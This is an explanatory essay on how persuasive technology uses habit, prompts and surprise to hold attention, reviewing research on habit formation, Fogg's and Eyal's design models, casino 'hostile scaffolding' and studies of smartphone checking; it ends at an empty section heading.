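# How persuasive technology uses habit, novelty and surprise to hold people's attention

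## The claim that people can be exploited through habit and surprise

Persuasive technology is interactive technology designed to change what people think or do, without coercion. Examples include a watch that reminds its wearer to take a walk and a social media app built to bring people back every evening. Critics say the makers of such social media apps exploit two ordinary human tendencies, forming habits and attending to the unexpected, to keep people using a product for longer than they would choose.

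Suppose a woman's phone buzzes at about nine o'clock, as it does most nights. She picks it up and opens the app, meaning only to find out why it buzzed. Among the holiday photographs, she sees that a former colleague, an accountant, has joined a circus. She scrolls on to see what else has happened and puts the phone down twenty minutes later.

The accusation has three parts, and the episode contains all of them. The first is that predictable prompts turn the use of a product into a habit. A prompt is anything a designer sends or shows to start an action, such as the buzz. If the buzz comes at the same hour, while she sits in the same chair, the hour and the chair may become cues, which are features of a situation that repetition has linked to an action. In time she may reach for the phone at nine without any buzz. The second part is that surprising content keeps people reading once an app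 is open, as the circus post did, though it played no part in getting her to pick up the phone. The third is that a system that learns from behaviour can tune prompts and surprises together, and can do so against the user's own wishes. Software may have chosen both the moment of the buzz and the position of the circus post by learning from what she did on earlier evenings.

Each part of the claim could be true without the others. Many people habitually open a feed that bores them, and a startling video can hold someone who has never used the app before. A learning system might work no better than a fixed daily timer. No single work sets out the combined claim, so anyone assessing it has to assemble it from research on attention, on learning from reward and on how the brain predicts what comes next. Much of that research began long before mobile phones existed.

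### From conditioning experiments to learning systems

The psychology of prompts and rewards draws heavily on the work of B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist who trained rats to press levers and pigeons to peck at discs for food. Ivan Pavlov had studied reflexes, in which a signal directly provoked salivation. In Skinner's experiments, the animal gets food after it acts, and a signal that was present when the action was rewarded makes the animal more likely to act again. González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2024), in *Attention is all they need*, interpret a phone's notification light as a signal of this kind, which indicates that checking will bring a reward. Skinner also found that unpredictable rewards are especially good at keeping an action going, and both designers and their critics rely on this result.

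Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so most of its cost falls on them. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) quotes the essay at length. Simon compared the problem to that of neighbours who had bought their daughter two rabbits, one male and one female. As rabbits multiply, lettuce becomes scarce. He used to suggest that friends work out what their newspaper cost once they counted the time spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel, and Simon allowed that the benefits might still outweigh the costs. He also argued that a new information system relieves people's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out, which a phone that passes on every message does not do.

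Castro and Pham, in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* (2020), define the attention economy as the market in which people exchange their attention for new media, such as the services of Facebook or YouTube.

Early examples of persuasive computing were benign. B. J. Fogg, a researcher at Stanford, introduced the word "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies", at a conference in 1997. *Captology* (Fogg, 1997) imagined a CD-ROM that entices children to eat vegetables and a web agent that persuades a retired couple to persist with their home page. A year later, *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defined persuasion by intention. A rainstorm may lead people to buy umbrellas, but it doesn't persuade them, because it has no intentions. Computers have none either, so a computer counts as persuasive only when the people who make it, distribute it or adopt it intend to change someone's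 attitudes or behaviour. By this definition, a dieter who buys a calorie counter is persuading herself. *Persuasive Technology* (Fogg, 2003) excluded deception as well as coercion from persuasion. Design methods followed, including Fogg's own behaviour model and the Hook model of the writer Nir Eyal.

The way the largest platforms came to earn their money raised the stakes. *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy* (McCann, O’Brolchain and colleagues, 2026), a review of 86 works, describes platforms that give their service away while advertisers pay for data about users and for the chance to influence them. Newspapers, radio and television sold their audiences too, but they could not watch each person in real time. The platforms' business depends on engagement, which is use of a product as measured by visits, time spent, clicks and messages. Engagement does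 not by itself show that anyone is satisfied, because twenty minutes of use counts the same whether the person was delighted or annoyed.

Advertising cannot be the whole explanation, though. McCann and colleagues point out that Mastodon and Bluesky, which are funded mainly by donations, sponsorship or grants, also use endless scrolling. They argue that once the big platforms had made their services free, every newcomer had to compete for the same users' attention. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that many people like not having to click through to a second page.

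Most recently, companies have let software learn what works on each person. Large platforms rely on recommender systems, which choose and order the items each user sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Their designers also run A/B tests, showing two versions of a feature to different groups of users and keeping the one that does better. In 2015, MIT Technology Review's *Technology and Persuasion* described an early and unusually frank example from GSN Games, which made mobile poker and bingo games. The company collected billions of signals a day from its players' phones and tablets. If two people downloaded the same game at the same moment, their versions could start to differ within five minutes. The company used how often, how eagerly and how fast a player pressed the screen to predict when that player was likely to lose interest, and it suggested other games well before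 then. An executive cited fast-growing revenue as proof that this worked, but the evidence is weak because good engineering and design also contributed, and the article gives no comparison with players whom the company left alone.

### Serving, persuading and exploiting

Heavy use of a product is not evidence of wrongdoing. If a user asks an app to tell her whenever her sister posts, the app serves a preference she already had by doing so. If she buys a fitness band that sends her messages about going to bed earlier, and she follows them knowing what the band is for, its makers have persuaded her. Jawbone, which sold such bands, credited its messages with 23 extra minutes of sleep a night, according to MIT Technology Review. Exploiting her would mean using a weakness of hers for someone else's benefit. The game company GSN is a borderline case. A bored player may be glad to hear of another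 game, but the suggestion comes before she has noticed that she would like to stop, and the company earns more the longer she plays, whether or not she is glad of the suggestion.

The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez have turned this intuition into an argument, which González de la Torre and colleagues and McCann and colleagues both take up. Bhargava and Velasquez start from the philosopher Allen Wood's account, in which exploiting someone means using their weakness or vulnerability for your own ends. Exploitation in this sense is not wrong in itself. A basketball player, for example, can fairly exploit a lapse in a defender's attention by passing the ball. Exploitation becomes wrong when it also shows disrespect for the person, and Bhargava and Velasquez think that social media companies that addict their users meet all of these conditions.

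The companies need people to stay on their platforms because time spent there brings in advertising revenue. Bhargava and Velasquez contrast this with tobacco, since a cigarette firm loses nothing if a loyal customer builds model bridges with its cigarettes instead of smoking them. A streaming service that sells subscriptions can also do well out of members who seldom watch.

Bhargava and Velasquez argue that users are vulnerable because addiction produces cravings and because hardly anyone can avoid the internet. A recovered gambler can keep out of casinos, but someone who has given up social media still needs a phone and a laptop for work, and seeing them may bring the craving back. They find the product disrespectful because of how it strengthens the addiction. Unlike a cigarette, a feed adapts to each user with data she supplies by using it, so she helps to make it more addictive for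 herself. They consider this a worse insult than paternalism, because a paternalist at least intends to do her good.

Some critics who make this claim anticipate the reply that the platforms also do a great deal of good. They answer that people could have the conversation, the news and the old friends without the variable rewards and endless scrolling, so the benefits cannot excuse the harm. This answer works better for autoplay, which a company can quickly remove, than for a recommender, which may keep a user on the platform too long but also help her find the things she came for.

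The word "addiction" raises a more serious difficulty. In the surveys that Bhargava and Velasquez cite, which used different questionnaires, 8.6 percent of social media users in a Peruvian sample were classed as addicted, compared with 36.9 percent in an Indian one. When Bhargava and Velasquez wrote, the American Psychiatric Association had not classified excessive internet use as an addiction. Lawson notes in *Simone Weil, the attention economy, and the annihilation of autonomy* that a California jury nevertheless held Meta and Google liable for fuelling a young woman's childhood addiction to their platforms. Even so, the argument as it stands hardly applies to someone who loses twenty minutes to a feed but is not addicted by any definition.

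### Hostile scaffolding

In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett offer a concept that does not depend on addiction. Philosophers of mind use "scaffolding" for things outside a person that change the mental demands of a task. A jacket on the bathroom door handle helps someone remember to dress smartly. A month planner lets her find two free weekdays in a row at a glance, where a bag of paper notes would take her ten minutes. Nearly all the examples in the literature are helpful, like these. But a creature that relies on its surroundings is vulnerable to anyone who can rearrange them. Timms and Spurrett call scaffolding hostile when it changes the demands of a task in ways that undermine the interests of the person attempting it and serve someone else's. A badly laid-out calendar that harms its owner isn't hostile in this sense, because nobody gains from it.

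Their main evidence comes from casinos, where they consider the small task of deciding whether to keep playing. Old mechanical slot machines made this somewhat easier, because a patient player could get a fair idea of the odds by watching the reels. In later machines, a random number generator determines the result and the reels only display it. The generator draws from a larger set of stops than the reels show, and the designers assign a disproportionate number of them to blanks and low-paying positions. The true odds are therefore worse than the reels suggest. In the 1984 patent, the inventor wrote openly that players should perceive better chances than the machine gives them. Because many of the losing stops are right next to a winning symbol, the machine also shows more near misses than a fair one would.

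In 2005 the casino company Harrah's tried more directly to keep players from stopping. Its system used each player's history to estimate how much they could lose, and over how long, and still keep playing. Shortly before a player reached the predicted "pain point", the system dispatched a "Luck Ambassador" with vouchers. The scheme backfired because players, especially the most valuable ones, disliked the interruption. Casinos moved to less intrusive methods, such as instant credits at the machine.

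The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that manipulation through shared resources is much of a danger. To mislead one passenger on an underground railway, a trickster would have to alter a great many maps and would gain almost nothing. Timms and Spurrett agree about maps but not about casinos, where the owner controls the whole building and tracks everyone inside. They think a phone allows similar control outside a building, since its user carries it everywhere and it transmits where she is and what she does. Like a gambler, she must decide from time to time whether to stop, and advertising income depends on her decision. Timms's *Hostile Scaffolding (MA Dissertation)* applies the same analysis to the game-like features of Twitter.

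The casino cases are based on patents and on systems that casinos installed. Extending them to phones is an argument by analogy, which is reasonable as far as motive and opportunity go but includes no measurement of how much longer people scroll. The definition of hostile scaffolding does have one clear advantage over Fogg's when software makes the choices. Fogg's requires a persuader who intends the change, while scaffolding is hostile if it works against the user and for someone else. A nine o'clock notification can therefore be hostile even if no employee chose it and a system selected it because it increased visits.

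### Sameness and change

The claim is puzzling because habits depend on sameness, while novelty-seeking depends on change. González de la Torre and colleagues give the example of a smoker whose habit may fall apart after the birth of a daughter, because the surroundings that supported it have changed and a new parent can no longer smoke at home. An established habit also depends little on reward, so someone used to checking their phone at nine tends to do it whether or not last night's feed was any good. Novelty, by contrast, soon stops holding people's attention when it is repeated.

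It is unclear how one product can use both habit and surprise to hold people's attention. If a user returns to a feed out of habit, the surprises she saw earlier were unnecessary for that visit, and a dull feed would have worked as well. If she returns because she hopes for another surprise, she is pursuing a reward and should lose interest once the rewards stop, so "habit" seems to be the wrong word for her behavior.

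Most feeds seem to combine habit and surprise by keeping the icon, the gesture and the hour the same and changing only what the user finds inside. This description doesn't show whether the surprises strengthen the habit of opening the app or only lengthen each visit, which a designer, a regulator or a user trying to cut down would want to know.

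## How repetition turns an action into a habit

Whether surprising content can strengthen the habit of opening an app depends on how habits form. In everyday speech, a habit is anything a person does often. Most psychologists use the word more narrowly, for an action that a cue triggers automatically because the person has repeated it in that situation. Such an action depends little on what the person wants at the time. If a woman opens her banking app every morning to check for a late payment and stops once it arrives, opening the app was not a habit in this sense.

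Habits usually begin as actions with a purpose. Suppose a man decides to eat a piece of fruit with his lunch, an example from *How are habits formed* (Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2010). For the first few days he has to remember the fruit, and he eats it because he wants to be healthier. As he repeats this at the same table, he comes to associate the table with the fruit. Eventually, sitting down to lunch makes him reach for an apple before he thinks about his health. *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals* (Wood and Neal, 2007) describes this as an "outsourcing" of control to the context. The cue can be a place, the action that usually comes just before, or a person who is usually there. Because the cue now starts the action, the action can continue after its reward has lost its value, so the man keeps eating apples even in months when they have little taste.

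Researchers cannot see the link between cue and action, so they usually measure automaticity, the degree to which an action starts without intention or thought. In a common questionnaire, the Self-Report Habit Index, people rate how far they agree with statements such as that they do something without thinking or would find it hard not to do it. The questionnaire is easy to use outside the laboratory, but people have to report on something they do without paying attention. A high score also does not rule out that the person is still acting toward a goal. Lally and colleagues accept that a complex action may become automatic while still serving its original purpose, and that their questionnaire could not distinguish this from habit.

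### Taking the value out of the reward

Animal researchers have a stricter test, outcome devaluation, which de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). A researcher trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets, then makes the pellets worthless by letting the rat eat its fill or making it feel sick after eating them. When the rat is returned to the box, it can press the lever again, but no pellets come out. If they did, the rat might stop only because it learned during the test that pressing now brings something unpleasant. A rat that presses less from the start must have been pressing to get the food.

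After moderate training, rats press the lever less once the food has been devalued. After extensive training they keep pressing, and researchers conclude that the box and the lever now trigger the pressing, regardless of how much the rats value the food.

A comparable test for a phone user would be to see what she does after all her friends leave a social network. If she knows they have left and still opens the app at nine o'clock as usual, habit is a good explanation. If she stops at once, she was opening it to see her friends, even if it felt automatic.

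### How long it takes

Lally and colleagues recruited 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students. Each chose a healthy action that they did not already do and tried to perform it once a day for 84 days, always after the same daily event. Some drank a bottle of water with lunch, and others ran for fifteen minutes before dinner. They were supposed to report on a website every day whether they had done it and answer the automaticity questions, which gave a score from 0 to 42. They received £30 for completing the study, whether or not they formed a habit.

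For many of them, scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Lally and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's scores:

A(t) = a − b·exp(−ct)

Here A(t) is automaticity on day t, a is the plateau, b is the gap between the starting score and the plateau, and c is the rate at which the gap closes. The remaining gap shrinks by the same fraction each day, so early repetitions add much more than late ones.

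For example, suppose someone starts at 5, levels off at 35 and has a c of 0.045 per day, close to the study's median of 0.042. The first day adds about 1.3 points and the sixtieth about 0.1. After a week, the score is about 13 and the rise is about 27 percent complete, since 1 − exp(−0.045 × 7) is 0.27. The rise is 61 percent complete after three weeks and about 95 percent after 66 days.

The curve fitted well for 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data. Those 39 took a median of 66 days to reach 95 percent of the plateau, with a range of 18 to 254 days. The longest times are extrapolations, because the study ended on day 84. People whose data fitted the curve badly had typically performed the action less often, and eight showed no rise in automaticity. A single missed day lowered the automaticity score by an average of only 0.29 points, and the score recovered when the person resumed.

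The figure of 66 days has since appeared in newspapers, coaching programmes and habit apps, although it is based on only 39 people. In *The Shape of Habits*, De Wit, Bieleke and colleagues set out a near-exact replication with a target of 800 participants at four universities. Wendy Wood, whose review of the plan appears with Dienes's *How much practice is needed before daily actions are performed* (2023), wondered whether people would get the same results without a daily questionnaire to remind them. Her question is also relevant to persuasive technology, because the questionnaire worked rather like a daily prompt.

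Researchers who can record behaviour can study habits without a questionnaire. In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) used records of gym visits and of handwashing by hospital staff. Neuroscience News reports that the data included over 12 million gym observations and over 40 million hospital observations. The method, described in Buyalskaya's thesis (2021), uses machine learning to measure how well the context predicts each person's choices. In an article for ABC 17 News, the researchers say they counted a habit as formed once a person's behaviour became highly predictable. Gym habits took about six months on average to form, and handwashing habits a few weeks, according to the Chen Institute's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*.

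In Medical Xpress (2023), Buyalskaya acknowledges a weakness in the handwashing estimate. The records begin when staff started wearing badges that tracked their handwashing, and some staff may already have had the habit. The team assumed that the badges disrupted the old routine, so workers had to rebuild it.

Predictable behaviour is not necessarily automatic. Someone who attends the same class every Tuesday because she likes the teacher is easy to predict, but she would stop if the teacher left. Buyalskaya and colleagues report that more predictable gym-goers responded less to a scheme to increase attendance, as one would expect if they went out of habit. But people with a full routine may also have had less room to add visits.

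*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits with 2,601 participants. Only four recorded how long a habit took to form. Two reported medians of 59 and 66 days, and a study of daily stretching reported means of 106 days for people who stretched in the morning and 154 for those who stretched in the evening. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. The 59-day median is less precise than it looks, because only 23 percent of that study's participants reached its threshold for a habit.

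Singh and colleagues also pooled 12 studies and found that habit scores rose by 0.69 standard deviations from the start of a study to its end. They judged 11 of the 20 studies in their review to have a high risk of bias, and about a third had no control group. All 20 concerned behaviour that is good for people, such as flossing, and the review left out attempts to give something up, such as social media. The time it takes to get used to flossing is at best a rough guide to how soon someone will open an app without thinking.

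People and actions differ too much for any single number of days to describe how long a habit takes to form. The popular figure of 21 days goes back to Maxwell Maltz's book *Psycho-Cybernetics*. Among the 39 people in Lally and colleagues' main analysis, the rate constant c ranged from 0.010 to 0.170. At the fastest rate, a person completes 95 percent of the rise in automaticity in 18 days, and at the slowest in 300.

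The number of days also depends on the threshold chosen. Lally and colleagues used 95 percent of the plateau score, which the person in the example reaches after 63 days. The same person would reach 90 percent after 48 days and 99 percent after 99 days. Reaching a plateau doesn't guarantee a strong habit, because some people level off at a modest score.

Automaticity sometimes goes down. Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Habit?*, analysed monthly surveys that 254 people completed over six months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that habits formed in some cases and decayed in others, depending partly on the behaviour.

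### Stale popcorn

A well-known experiment in a campus cinema showed that human habits can outlast their reward. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, gave 98 people a box of popcorn each and showed them 15 minutes of film trailers. Some of the popcorn was an hour old and some was a week old. Neal and colleagues measured habit by how often people ate popcorn at the cinema. People liked the stale popcorn less whether their habit was weak or strong. Those with weak habits ate less when the popcorn was stale, by about 30 percent of the box. Neal and colleagues report that those with strong habits ate about 63 percent of the box whether it was fresh or stale.

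Another 60 people watched music videos in a nearby meeting room, where even those with strong cinema habits ate only about half as much stale popcorn as fresh. The researchers then returned to the cinema with 89 new participants and made some of them eat with the hand they didn't normally use, by giving them a box with a handle that kept their usual hand busy. As before, people with strong habits who ate with their usual hand ate the stale popcorn as readily as the fresh. Those who had to switch hands ate less of the stale popcorn, though this difference just missed statistical significance. The unfamiliar movement seems to have made them decide about each handful.

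Habitual eaters may not have eaten quite as much stale popcorn as fresh. In the first experiment, they left about 10 percent more of the box when the popcorn was stale. Neal and colleagues treat this as no difference because a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = .162), but a larger experiment might well have found a modest preference for fresh popcorn. The stronger evidence is that the effect of staleness depended on the combination of habit and setting, and in the second experiment on the combination of habit and the hand people ate with. Both results were statistically significant, though not by much (p = .043 and p = .029).

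### Five failures in the laboratory

Neal and colleagues compared people who already had different habits, so they could not show that repetition had caused the difference. To show that repetition is the cause, researchers have to train some people for longer than others and then devalue the reward, as they do with rats. When de Wit and colleagues published their paper, only one experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues with 31 participants, had produced this effect of longer training in humans. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce it five times between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time.

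In the first experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Most stopped pressing for that wrist, and extra practice did not significantly affect how well students limited their pressing to the wrist that could still be shocked. A version with unpleasant noises and up to 96 repetitions of each signal also showed no clear sign of stronger habits.

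In another experiment, participants earned pictures of coins by pressing the correct key. A fictitious stock-market crash then made some of the coins worthless, and participants had to stop responding to the signals for those coins. They did this equally well whether they had practised a signal 160 times or 32 times.

The last two attempts closely copied Tricomi and colleagues' procedure. In New York, people pressed keys to earn M&M's and corn chips, and a snack became available every ten seconds on average, however often they pressed. Animal research suggests that rewards timed this way produce habits more readily than rewards given after a certain number of presses. One group trained for one day and pressed about 1,900 times on average, and the other trained for three days and pressed about 8,600 times. Everyone then ate one of the two snacks until they wanted no more. Both groups pressed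 less for that snack afterward, and the longer training made no detectable difference. The repeat in Amsterdam, which used popcorn instead of corn chips, also failed to find an effect of longer training.

Three days of training is short compared with years of going to the cinema. Telling people that one wrist is now safe also prompts them to think about what they are doing, which could hide a habit that would appear when they are less attentive. Repetition may therefore still create habits in humans, even though the five failures show that someone can repeat an action thousands of times and then stop when the reward is no longer worth having.

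Later attempts have had mixed results. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people trained with a game on a mobile app, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But those who engaged most with the app, and so had the most practice and rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications*, a preprint on five pilot studies with 177 people, refers in its subtitle to "challenges" with a similar approach. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants from one version and 30 percent from another, and had not yet compared performance on the task with people's habits in daily life.

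### Cues or fast decisions

The mixed results allow for competing accounts of what a habit is. In the traditional account, repetition links a stimulus to a response in memory, so the sight of the phone at nine o'clock triggers the movement directly, regardless of the user's goals. In the rival account, she still acts for a goal, but so quickly and with so little awareness that the action feels automatic. She may expect, without putting it into words, that opening the app will relieve a dull moment.

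De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, argues that people may be pursuing a goal even when reducing a reward's value doesn't seem to change their behaviour. Researchers may have reduced the value too little, tested too few people or devalued the wrong thing. In his example, players of a computer game press keys to obtain pictures of fruit, some of which are worth points. Players who kept pressing for fruit that was no longer worth anything seemed to be acting out of habit. But when De Houwer and his colleagues changed the value of the points themselves, the players changed their behaviour, which suggests that they had been trying to earn points all along.

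De Houwer offers a similar explanation of the popcorn experiment. For someone who always has popcorn at the cinema, a film may feel incomplete without it, and she may put up with the taste for the sake of the occasion. There is no such occasion in a meeting room, which explains the difference between the two rooms. It explains less well why habitual eaters became fussier when they used the wrong hand, since a film without popcorn should have felt just as incomplete to them. De Houwer says that a goal-based explanation needs support from further studies, because a critic can always propose another goal to account for the behaviour.

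Some evidence does support the traditional account. Neal and colleagues cite an experiment in which habitual runners were shown words for the places where they ran, such as "forest", too briefly to notice them. The words brought running to mind, while reminders of the runners' goals did not. Studies of brain damage in rodents also suggest that separate circuits support habits and goal-directed action. However, people can think of running without going for a run, and both circuits can be active at once. In *Habit in Personality and Social Psychology*, Wood still holds that habits are links between contexts and responses, but she now says they work alongside goals and often help people achieve them.

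Weak self-control can also look like a strong habit. Someone who keeps responding for a worthless reward may have an unusually strong link between cue and action, or may have trouble acting on their goals. De Wit and colleagues think such trouble may explain why people with compulsive disorders do badly on devaluation tests. Similarly, a tired person who keeps scrolling may have ordinary habits but little self-control left. The evidence so far supports the idea that familiar cues, as well as current goals, affect behaviour, but not the stronger idea that goals stop affecting an action once it becomes familiar.

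### What a designer can build on

Designers can encourage a habit by making the action frequent and easy and attaching it to a stable cue. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, people who exercised, washed their hands, took medication or smoked more often, and in more stable settings, reported that the action was more automatic. A stable setting mattered less for handwashing when people saw it as simple. Opening an app is simpler still, and many users do it several times a day, so it may become automatic sooner than going to the gym. The results with the wrong hand also give a company that relies on habit a reason to leave familiar buttons where they are, because a new layout could make users think about what they are doing.

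The contribution of reward is less clear. Clark Hull, the behaviourist whose work inspired Lally and colleagues' curve, thought that repetition strengthens a habit only when a reward follows. Lally and colleagues gave no rewards for performing the action and automaticity still grew, but their volunteers had chosen things they wanted to do. In *Habits, Quick and Easy*, people who found an action more rewarding also found it more automatic, except for smoking. A study of exercise classes, *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?*, found that people who felt better during the term later reported more automaticity, while the number of classes they attended made no significant difference. They attended only seven on average, which may have been too few for repetition to matter.

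These are correlations, but they suggest that surprises in a feed could help form the habit of opening it, by giving people a reason to return and making the visits pleasant.

People often want to do the things they do out of habit. Rebar and colleagues (2025) asked people six times a day for a week what they were doing. Habit had started 65 percent of the actions, and people carried out 88 percent of them habitually, but 76 percent were in line with their intentions. So at least 41 percent of the actions were both started by habit and intended. If a user visits at nine o'clock every evening, a company can't tell from the record of her visits whether she comes because of the hour or because she wants to see her friends. If she comes for her friends, she may stop as soon as they leave.

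## Prompts, notifications and the habit of checking

Habits can take months to form, but a company can send its users a notification at any time. Fogg's *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009) gives the best-known account of when such a message works. A person acts only if she is motivated enough, able to act and prompted, all at the same moment. Fogg's website, *Fogg Behavior Model*, shortens this to B = MAP, for behaviour, motivation, ability and prompt. In 2009 he called the prompt a "trigger".

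In Fogg's model, strong motivation can make up for a difficult task, and an easy task can make up for weak motivation, but nothing can make up for a missing prompt. Suppose a clinic texts a man to ask whether he will give blood. If he is willing and the clinic is next door, a reminder may be all he needs. If the clinic is two hours away, he has to be much keener. If the text arrives while he is driving, he can't act on it, and by the evening he may have forgotten. The usual advice to designers, which follows from this model, is to make the action easier. The Behavioral Scientist's *The Fogg Behavior Model* recommends this on the grounds that it nearly always works better than trying to make people want the action more.

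B = MAP is closer to a threshold than a multiplication, and Fogg gives no units for M, A or P. A prompt produces the action if M is greater than f(A), the motivation needed at a given level of ability, which falls as the action gets easier. Fogg draws this threshold as a curve but gives no equation for it. The model therefore can't predict how many of a thousand people will open an app when their phones buzz, or how many more would do so if opening it took one tap fewer.

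Fogg's model can explain any result after the fact. If a woman ignores the buzz, she wasn't motivated, or she was busy, or she didn't notice it. Fogg's website states as a rule that when someone does not act, at least one of the three elements is missing. The site also calls the model universal and mentions more than 1,900 academic publications that refer to it, which is evidence that people use the model, not that anyone has confirmed it. The model is a sensible checklist for a designer whose reminders aren't working, but it has little to offer on what happens after the hundredth repetition. *Habits make smartphone use more pervasive* (Oulasvirta, Rattenbury and colleagues, 2011) addresses that gap.

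### From the buzz to boredom

In *Hooked* (2014), Nir Eyal tries to describe how prompts turn into habits. His Hook model is a loop with four steps: trigger, action, variable reward and investment. For the woman whose phone buzzes at nine, the buzz is the trigger and opening the app is the action, which Eyal analyses with Fogg's model. The reward is variable because she doesn't know what she will find. Investment is anything she puts into the product that makes it more useful to her or leads to another prompt. If she comments on the post about the accountant who joined the circus, his reply will make her phone buzz again.

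Eyal thinks that after enough turns of this loop, a feeling such as boredom, loneliness or uncertainty starts the action in place of a notification. He calls these feelings "internal triggers", but they are cues rather than prompts, because nobody sends them. The difference matters to a company because its notifications compete with those of every other app, and a user can turn them off. She will still get bored from time to time.

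Antti Oulasvirta warned in *Study exposes habit formation in smartphone users* (2011) that people who habitually pick up their phones when bored will systematically miss more important things happening around them. But picking up a phone when bored isn't necessarily a habit, since people may do it simply because they expect the phone to entertain them.

Eyal put the loop together from successful products and separate findings in psychology. He did not compare a product that had all four steps with one that lacked a step, and products that used the same techniques and failed are easy to overlook. The evidence for the individual steps is uneven. Researchers have tested notifications in field experiments and have long studied unpredictable rewards in the laboratory. It is plausible that people return to an app because they have invested in it, since anyone would be reluctant to abandon ten years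 of photographs, but this reluctance could simply make it harder to switch apps without helping to form a habit. The accusation against persuasive technology depends most on the claim that feelings replace notifications as the prompt to open an app, and the evidence for this comes mainly from studies of how people check their phones.

### The checking habit

Oulasvirta and his colleagues looked for habits in records of phone use and mostly found one simple kind, which they called the checking habit. People repeatedly open the phone for a few seconds to see whether anything is new.

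One study compared 136 American smartphone users, tracked in 2009, with 160 laptop users from 2007. As a stand-in for habitual use, it counted sessions that lasted less than 30 seconds, came at least ten minutes after the previous one and consisted at least half of applications that offer an informational reward, such as messages or a web browser. Phone users had 3.4 of these a day on average and laptop users 0.4. Phone use was also spread more evenly through the day. But a short session doesn't prove that the user opened the phone without thinking, since someone who wants to know whether her train is late also needs only a few seconds.

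Their field experiment bears more directly on design. In 2004 and 2005, the researchers gave two small groups in Finland, a family and some high-school students with a business, phones that recorded everything they did on them. For part of the study, the contact list also showed live information about other group members, such as their district and whether they had used their phones recently. With this information, people briefly woke the phone an average of 12.1 times a day, compared with 5.4 without it, and scrolled through the contact list 0.9 times a day instead of 0.1. They also used other applications more, 16.0 times a day compared with 9.7, which led Oulasvirta and colleagues to suggest that checking can be a "gateway" to further use.

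These people received no extra notifications and checked more because there was more to find. This strongly supports the idea that changing content brings people back, although the comparison involved only about nine people and had no separate control group. It is weaker evidence of habit. Oulasvirta and colleagues treat the rise in frequency as a rise in habit strength, although they warn earlier in the paper that frequent behaviour and habit are not the same thing. A better test would be to remove the live information and see whether people kept checking. The family did go back to the ordinary contact list, but the analysis compares all the periods with live information to all the periods without it, so it doesn't show whether the checking continued after the information was removed.

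The researchers also asked twelve business students in Helsinki to keep a diary during their first two weeks with a new phone. The students reported 702 sessions. In nineteen cases, a student recorded the same activity, such as reading email or the news, at least ten times. On average, 1.35 situations accounted for half of the occasions in each case. One student checked the news, Facebook and Gmail in lectures and on the way to places. This fits the theory that habits depend on particular cues. But the students did not check more often in the second week than in the first, and they checked less at weekends, when they slept late and saw their friends. Most did not mind their own checking. One wondered whether frequent checking was spoiling email, because messages no longer piled up and there were no surprises left.

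### Most checks begin without a notification

Phone records can't show what someone was doing just before she picked up the phone. To capture this, Heitmayer and Lahlou (2021), in *Why are smartphones disruptive?*, asked 37 people in their twenties, mostly in London, to wear a seven-gram camera at eye level as they went about their day. The cameras recorded over 200 hours of video, including 1,130 phone interactions. Participants then watched the recordings with a researcher and explained what they had been doing.

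Notifications started only 11 percent of participants' interactions with their phones. The participants began the other 89 percent themselves, usually with the phone on silent or too far away to notice. Half of the interactions lasted 23 seconds or less, and half of the gaps between them lasted 137 seconds or less. About one interaction in six was a glance at the lock screen, which took five seconds on average. Even these glances seldom followed a notification.

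Many participants were surprised by what they saw. One compared picking up the phone to covering her mouth when she coughs. Another saw that, after an hour of cooking, she had looked at her phone for fifteen minutes while the food went cold. She had been hungry and could not explain why she did it. Almost all of them sometimes unlocked the phone, opened and closed a few apps and put it down again without having done anything.

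The participants had silenced their phones but still picked them up every few minutes, which suggests that companies' notifications do not directly cause most phone checks. According to an article by the LSE, Heitmayer concludes that users are distracting themselves, and that no designer can do anything about someone who silences a phone and then checks it anyway.

When participants noticed a notification, they nearly always dropped what they were doing to look at it. Notifications caused few of the interactions partly because people had taken care not to notice them. People may also have learned from earlier notifications that the phone often has something for them, but the recordings covered only a few days of each person's life, so they can't show how the checking began. Designers also decide what people find when they look. In the Finnish experiment, a livelier contact list more than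 doubled the number of times people woke their phones, without any additional notifications.

Heitmayer and Lahlou also argue that checking follows an internal rhythm, because the time between interactions hardly varied with place or company. The evidence for this is weaker than for the 89 percent figure. The differences were not statistically significant, but those for work (p = .065) and company (p = .05) came close, and a larger sample might well have shown an effect. The evidence is stronger for the length of interactions, which were clearly shorter at work and in company. Sessions that began with a notification were also shorter, at 43 seconds compared with an average of 94 for all sessions. Answering a message gives a person an obvious point at which to put the phone down, which she lacks if she picked it up for no particular reason.

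The habit seems to spread to other devices. In University of Oulu research on smartwatches, only about one notification in ten led people to use the watch. Wearers also took quick looks without any prompt, a habit they appeared to have brought over from their phones.

### Taking the prompts away

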